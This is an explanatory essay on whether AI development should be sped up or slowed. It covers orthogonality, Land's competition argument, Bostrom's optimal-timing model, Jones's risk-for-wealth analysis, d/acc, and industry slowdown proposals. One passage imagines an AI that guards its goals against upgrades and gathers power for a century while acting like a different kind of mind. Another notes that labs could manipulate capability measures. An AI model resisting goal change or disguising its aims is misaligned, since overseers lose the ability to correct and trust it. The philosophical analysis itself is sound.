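Bostrom argues that a mind might be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp moral truths, or to care about them. This is his answer to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is good and then want it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with no concern for pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning, for example by scheduling all his most painful operations for Tuesdays.

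Land replies in blog posts such as "Against Orthogonality", which *Of Machines and Monkeys* discusses. He starts from the means that nearly any advanced AI would have reason to seek, such as resources and greater intelligence. In nature, he argues, every final goal began as a means. He also argues that a mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will beat one that uses it for anything else. He concludes that intelligent minds end up valuing greater intelligence as an end in itself.

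He has a point about where goals come from. Parental love and the taste for sugar probably evolved because they helped people survive and have children, and people now value both for their own sake. But evolution turned many different means into ends, and some of them now work against reproduction, as when people use contraception to spend more time on music or friends. This history gives no reason to expect intelligence to be the only end left.

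Bostrom also gives a reason why an intelligent agent would protect its goals. Suppose an AI wants to plant trees and can plant 1,000 a year. One upgrade would make it clever enough to plant 5,000. Another would make it even cleverer, but then it would care only about intelligence and plant none. The AI judges both upgrades by its current goal, so it takes the first. It would need a motive to give up trees, and its strongest motive is to plant them. This is an objection to Land, who finds it absurd that a mind able to redesign itself would stay loyal to a goal that someone else gave it. An AI's goals might still change by accident, or because it wants to win the trust of others, but neither would reliably lead it to value intelligence above everything else.

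Land has a better argument from competition, which could eliminate the tree-planter whatever its goals. But the tree-planter could gather power for a century, behaving just like a mind that valued only intelligence, and plant its trees afterwards. Even if it planted trees from the start, it might fall only slightly behind. If it grew by 9.9% a year and its rival by 10%, the rival would be less than 10% larger after a century. Land's argument therefore works only if competition is so fierce that small differences are fatal, and so lasting that nobody can ever stop to enjoy what they have won.

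Even then, showing what will win would not show that it deserves to. If Land thinks that reason, and not just competition, would lead every mind to the same goal, he has to explain why that goal would be greater intelligence rather than, for example, kindness.

### If slowing down were impossible

A defender of e/acc could reply that moral objections are pointless because nobody can stop the process anyway. This appeals to a principle usually associated with Immanuel Kant, that "ought" implies "can". People have no duty to do what they can't do, so if they can't slow technology down, they have no duty to try to succeed at it. But they don't acquire a duty to speed it up either:

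| What people can change | Duty to slow it down | Duty to speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| Neither slow it down nor speed it up | None | None |
| Only speed it up | None | Only if faster is better |
| Both | Only if slower is better | Only if faster is better |

A doctor who can't cure a dying patient has no duty to cure her, but this gives him no reason to hasten her death. He can still relieve her pain. In the same way, people who couldn't change the speed of AI development might still be able to make it safer, or to help those who lose their jobs.

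It also matters who "can" refers to. One company may be unable to slow the whole industry, while twenty companies and two governments could do it together. Each of them might then have a duty to propose an agreement or join one. An agreement could be difficult to reach without being impossible. And people can be to blame for failing to do something they made impossible themselves. A man who gambles away the money he owes can't repay it on time, but he is still to blame. A company that campaigned against a treaty would be in a similar position if it later used the lack of a treaty as an excuse.

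### Accepting Land's description and rejecting his conclusion

In his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander agreed with much of Land's description of competition but drew the opposite conclusion. He took the name Moloch, an ancient god to whom parents sacrificed their children, from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. He used it to mean competitive processes that make everyone give up what they value, even though nobody wants the result.

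One of his examples works like the story of the Italian cities and the cannon. If 1,000 fish farms on a lake all pay to filter their waste, each earns $700 a month. A farmer who switches his filter off earns $999, while the others drop to $699. The others have the same incentive, and if they all switch their filters off, they all earn nothing.

Alexander fears that intense enough competition would eliminate everything people care about, including art, leisure and love, because those who sacrificed these things would outcompete those who didn't. Land accepts something like this prospect and sides with the process. Alexander answers that the process doesn't protect even its supporters. A society that gave up everything for efficiency might last a little longer than its neighbours, but machines with no human values would eventually be more efficient still.

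Alexander's remedy is risky. He doubts that ordinary institutions can resist competition forever, since they also compete with one another, and he hopes people will build a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition. But if orthogonality is true, nobody can count on a superintelligence to have those values, and one without rivals could make a mistake permanent. Competition at least limits the damage any single ruler can do. That doesn't mean people should leave competition alone, though. Inspections and fines could be enough to save the fish farmers' lake without a superintelligence, just as they were enough for the two cities.

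### Trusting nature and trusting successors

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the trust behind such views in his 2024 essay series, *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. He uses "deep atheism" to mean a thorough distrust of both nature and intelligence as such. Nature produced smallpox as well as music, so its processes don't guarantee a good result. If orthogonality is true, intelligence doesn't guarantee one either. Accelerationists who are happy to let the process choose humanity's successors are trusting both nature and intelligence.

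Beff Jezos and bayeslord defend that trust by pointing to evolution. They say human intelligence would never have appeared if every earlier species had feared its own offshoots. But humans are one of the luckier results of evolution, so they will naturally think well of it. Evolution also produced parasites that lost the eyes and limbs of their ancestors. And even if humans are glad to exist, it doesn't follow that an earlier species would have had a duty to die out for their sake.

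They also compare concern for the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. The comparison is fair against someone who thinks that only human bodies can matter, but Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that AI systems will deserve moral concern, and wants people to meet them with gentleness. He also recalls Timothy Treadwell, who loved wild bears and spent 13 summers among them in Alaska before one killed him and his girlfriend in 2003. Treadwell wasn't wrong to care about the bears, but his care didn't make them safe.

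Carlsmith is just as wary of the opposite response, in which people who distrust nature and machines try to control everything themselves. If a small difference in values can lead to a terrible future once a powerful mind acts on it, then people who gained that much power would be dangerous too, since their values also differ. He therefore looks at how people with different values already live together, such as by sharing power and respecting one another's boundaries, and asks how far these practices could extend to AI.

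On this view, people could welcome machines as successors or companions without handing the future to whichever machines competition produces. They would first want to know whether the machines were conscious and how the machines would treat the remaining people.

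## What does self-acceleration imply for how fast AI should be developed?

If people can change the pace of AI development, self-acceleration gives them a reason to prepare early and to keep the ability to slow down later, when new systems would arrive fastest. Whether they should go faster or slower now depends instead on how dangerous advanced AI is, how quickly safety research can reduce the danger, and how much future generations count.

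### Lives lost while cures wait

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize think full automation is desirable as well as inevitable, partly because AI might help to cure diseases that are killing people now. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, getting it a year earlier would save about 31 million lives.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building a superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. He begins with a choice between launching one now and never launching one. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 −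 x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. Comparing launch only with never launching also makes the gamble look better than it is. A patient who must choose between surgery today and no surgery at all should accept more risk than one who could have a safer operation next year.

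A slowdown needn't cover all of AI, either. Companies could go on using existing systems to design drugs while holding back more powerful ones. Bostrom accepts that people could wait much longer for superintelligence if medicine found a way to slow ageing without it.

### A year's delay against a cut in risk

Suppose that launching today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that another year of safety research would reduce that risk. Bostrom gives someone who expects to live 40 more years a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, so they have a 97.5% chance of surviving a one-year delay. Waiting improves their overall chance of survival if 97.5% times the chance of surviving the launch is more than 80%. The research therefore has to cut the risk from 20% to below about 18%.

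Bostrom extends this reasoning to find the best delay, t*:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+s)}{m_0-m_1}$$

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and s is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

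| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly fall in risk is a percentage of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% to 18%. Delays are short when research reduces the risk quickly, because the risk is soon low. They are often also short when research barely reduces the risk, because waiting achieves little.

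But Bostrom's death rate is too high for short delays. The 62 million people who die each year are about 0.8% of the world's population, less than a third of his 2.5%. He spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are young enough to have decades left. At the actual rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from 20% to about 19.4%.

With a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, correcting 2.5% to 0.8% in the formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. That is somewhat of an overestimate, because today's population would grow older during the delay and more of them would die each year, but the best delay would still be several years.

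Whether a delay benefits someone also depends on their age. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying within the year would gain from waiting a year only if the delay cut the risk from AI from 20% to below 16%. A healthy 20-year-old, with about a 0.07% chance of dying, would gain from waiting a year for almost any improvement in safety. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since many of them are old or ill.

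### Counting future generations

Bostrom's calculation leaves out everyone who might be born later. His earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counted them, considering how many lives humanity could support if it settled nearby galaxies. He estimated that, even on cautious assumptions, each second of delay loses the chance of 100 trillion lives.

This might seem to be an overwhelming argument for speed. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a few years' delay would lose only a tiny part of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, these cuts in a 20% risk would justify a year's delay:

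| Whose lives count | Cut needed |
|---|---|
| People alive today, at Bostrom's death rate | about 2 percentage points |
| People alive today, at the actual death rate | about 0.6 percentage points |
| Everyone who might ever live | about one in a billion |

Many philosophers reject the last row because they think nobody is harmed if a possible person never exists. Someone who accepts it still has to show that a delay would reduce the risk. If a pause let a more reckless developer take the lead, it could raise the risk by far more than one in a billion, and the same calculation would then be a reason not to pause. For anyone who gives full weight to the distant future, the decision to slow down depends almost entirely on whether doing so is safer, because the years lost hardly matter.

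### How much risk is wealth worth?

Faster AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much danger that would justify. He estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to a typical American, roughly six times their annual consumption. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly chance of extinction. The expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, which is less than the 10% gain. If the danger is 2% a year, the loss is 12%, which is more than the gain, and people should stop at once.

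Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% to show how sensitive the answer is. The answer also depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, people should accept the 1% annual risk of extinction for 40 years. They would end up 55 times richer, with a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If each doubling helps only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%.

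In a second version, extinction is a single risk at the moment people adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking:

| Benefit of each doubling of consumption | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

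In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because money can improve a life only so much. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, so the argument for speed is strongest when it is based on advances in medicine. The table also suggests that unlimited acceleration is worth little more than fast, steady growth, unless people value money as in the top row.

Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider extinction worse and accept less risk than the table allows. He also leaves out safety research, so the choice is again between AI at its present level of danger and no AI. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) adds the option of a pause. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

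### Could going faster be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress can improve humanity's chances of long-term survival. Suppose weapons create a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year until later inventions remove the danger. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is about 4.9%. If all technology advances twice as fast, it takes 25 years and the risk falls to about 2.5%. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because the yearly risk would continue until a catastrophe happened.

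Their key assumption is that yearly risk depends on the level of technology, and that acceleration brings every relevant technology forward together, including the protective ones. In one example where this fails, technology makes the world more dangerous while separate safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. Slow technological growth then leaves some chance of surviving forever, but faster growth outruns the safety measures and makes an eventual catastrophe certain.

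Wealth can also make people safer, because richer people value extra consumption less and will give up more of it for protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore expect risk to rise at first and later fall. In their main simulation, the yearly risk is 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. Rushing the launch of one AI system would cancel nearly all of this gain if it added one percentage point of extinction risk.

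The simulation also assumes that governments make the best possible trade-off between safety and consumption, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an argument that real governments fall far short of this. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an early draft, asked why the draft's graphs covered hundreds of years when most discussions of AI risk concern the next 20 to 100. If AI becomes dangerous within a few years, people may not have time to become richer and more cautious first.

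The danger may also come from developing a technology instead of living with it. If each of ten experiments has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the world has about a 90% chance of surviving all ten, whether they take ten years or five. Stopping after five experiments would raise the chance of survival to 95%. If haste doubled the danger of each experiment, the chance of surviving all ten would drop to 82%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration could help or harm with risks of this kind, depending partly on how well governments respond.

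Strong self-acceleration makes this second kind of danger more important. In the hyperbolic example, the level of technology, A, takes only 1.25 years to rise from 8 to 16. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the total risk over that time is about 0.13%, and doubling the speed would reduce it by only about 0.06 percentage points. So if AI already moves quickly through its most dangerous stages, speeding it up further would gain little. Most of the danger would come from building each system before anyone knew how to control it.

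In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high if some risky technology already exists. Nuclear weapons clearly meet that condition. The argument is weaker for an AI system that nobody has built, because never building it would avoid its risk completely.

### When progress brings the end forward

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord raises a different problem for the view that faster progress makes the future better. Civilisation will end one day, and the value of speeding up progress depends on whether doing so would also bring that end sooner.

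Suppose civilisation would last five centuries, and the numbers stand for how good life is in each:

| | Century 1 | Century 2 | Century 3 | Century 4 | Century 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal progress | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| A century ahead, same end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| A century ahead, end comes a century sooner | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 14 |

Faster progress would not change the end date if an asteroid destroyed civilisation, but it would bring the date forward if civilisation destroyed itself soon after inventing a particular weapon. In the second case, speeding up all progress would mean skipping one of the early centuries and getting nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album where every song is better than the last. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

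Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he wants someone to find a good answer because he favours progress. Protection against natural disasters can't be much of an answer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year, so getting perfect protection a year earlier would add very little. The dangers people create are larger, and faster progress may bring them forward.

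If a dangerous AI system would end civilisation soon after its invention, speeding up all technology would bring that end sooner. If better technology would instead make such an end less likely, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument applies. The benefits of past progress don't show which is true, because medicine and electricity could have improved life for two centuries while also bringing a final disaster closer.

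### Why time may be worth most later on

If progress depends only on the level already reached, a one-year pause delays every later stage by a year, whenever the pause happens. But its timing determines which stage gets the extra year. In the hyperbolic example, a pause when A is 1 lengthens the first doubling from 10 years to 11, but the step from 8 to 16 still takes 1.25 years. A pause when A is 8 lengthens that step to 2.25 years. If researchers need two years with systems at level 8 to learn how to control those at level 16, only the later pause gives them enough time.

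Later safety research may also achieve more, because researchers can study the system that worries them instead of guessing what it will be like. Bostrom assumes that once a superintelligence is ready to launch, safety research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for another year, and then 5%. On these figures, a 16-month pause would cut a 20% risk to about 10%. In one of his scenarios, where the system is ready today, 16 months is also the best length for the pause. He advises moving quickly until a system is ready to launch, then slowing down before launching it.

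In one of Bostrom's scenarios, where the risk is 20% and the system would normally be ready in five years, the best plan is to finish it immediately and then pause for 16 months. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this worrying and, in *full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerationism. That description fits the years before the system is ready, but not the pause. The plan also depends on safety rates that Bostrom chose for illustration. If the pause failed, people would have given up five years of preparation and gained almost no time with the finished system.

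A late pause could easily fail, partly because a rival that broke an agreement would have more chips by then. People might also notice too late that a pause was needed. In the example, if they took six months to recognise that A had reached 8, it would already be at 10. Governments would therefore need to agree in advance on what should trigger a pause and how to check that everyone had stopped.

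Bostrom points out that if people pause AI development too early and nothing seems to come of it, they may be less willing to pause again when it would do more good. But slowing down early can still help if it gives governments time to build inspection systems, or if safety research makes steady progress without the newest AI. The case for waiting also weakens if scarce chips or harder problems keep AI progress from accelerating, because later stages then wouldn't become so short.

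AI could speed up safety research as well. If safety researchers got twice as much done each month while AI progress also doubled in speed, they would be no further behind. But they would still need a way to check work done by AI systems they didn't yet trust. Some safety measures, such as new laws or secure data centres, also can't be developed as quickly as software.

### Changing the order instead of the speed

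Differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002 and Drago defends, means developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones instead of choosing one speed for all technology. For example, having vaccines ready before someone releases an engineered virus could save millions of lives.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, developed the idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, in response to e/acc's call to speed everything up. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential". Buterin wants faster progress on things that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as cleaner indoor air, early warning of epidemics and more secure software. He prefers defences that many people can use themselves, because a central authority strong enough to protect everyone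 could also oppress them.

In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin went beyond defences and suggested that, if stricter measures became necessary, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. Large AI chips might need regular permission from several international bodies to keep working. This would allow the late pause that self-acceleration makes valuable, but it would require far more central control than the rest of his programme.

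D/acc can still help if the order of inventions is fixed, because people can shorten the time between a threat and the defense against it. Suppose the first AI system that can design a dangerous virus is also the first that can design a vaccine against it. Nobody can then invent the vaccine before the threat becomes possible. If the tool became public in year 10 and the vaccine were ready in year 12, the world would be exposed for two years. If the developer gave the tool only to vaccine researchers until year 11, and extra funding made the vaccine ready six months sooner, the world would be exposed for only six months.

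Many defences also depend on technologies that already exist. Engineers have known for decades how to filter germs out of indoor air, and even if inventions come in a fixed order, that order doesn't determine when schools and hospitals install the filters. If AI accelerates itself, this is a reason to start installing them early, because refitting a country's buildings could take years while a new AI system might follow the last within months.

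It can be hard to tell a defensive technology from a dangerous one. AI that finds weaknesses in software, for example, helps both the engineers who fix them and the criminals who exploit them. Forethought also argues that if speeding up everything would be harmful but speeding up some things would be good, then speeding up the rest must be worse than speeding up everything. People who accept this argument for speeding up protective technologies may therefore have to accept delays in others.

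### Who would control the pace?

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed slowing AI in stages. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman thought in 2015 that AI was almost certainly unstoppable, but this proposal works only if the leading companies can stop, at least for a time.

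The companies would also need to measure how capable their systems are. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower number means better predictions.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to manipulate. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A model trained this way might get much better at planning or programming, and so more dangerous, without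 predicting text any better or reaching the limit.

At the pace METR measured, a company that kept training during a safety review of about 3.6 months might end the review with a system that could handle tasks twice as long as the reviewed system could. The limits would therefore have to cover systems that companies are still training or using privately, as well as those they sell.

Each way of slowing AI depends on somebody being able to control something different:

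| Approach | What someone would have to control |
|---|---|
| The leading company pauses by itself | Its own development, until a rival catches up |
| Companies agree on staged limits | Every leading company's training, with a measure that none can manipulate |
| One government orders a pause | Companies in its territory, and its own military projects |
| Governments agree on a worldwide pause | Secret projects in every country |
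| D/acc | Which defences get money, and how soon people install them |

Bostrom finds the first approach relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that today's leaders are only a few months ahead, much less than most of the delays in his results. A worldwide pause could last longer, but he worries that it might become permanent or require oppressive enforcement.

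Competition law is also an obstacle to agreements between companies. It generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because customers may end up paying more for something worse. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The subscribers assume that a few companies can slow the industry together, which people who call acceleration unstoppable deny.

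The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption to let companies discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

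A government could avoid much of this difficulty by setting the limits itself, because companies that obey a law aren't making a private deal to hold back. But it would need its own experts to decide when a system had reached a limit, and would still have no authority over developers abroad.
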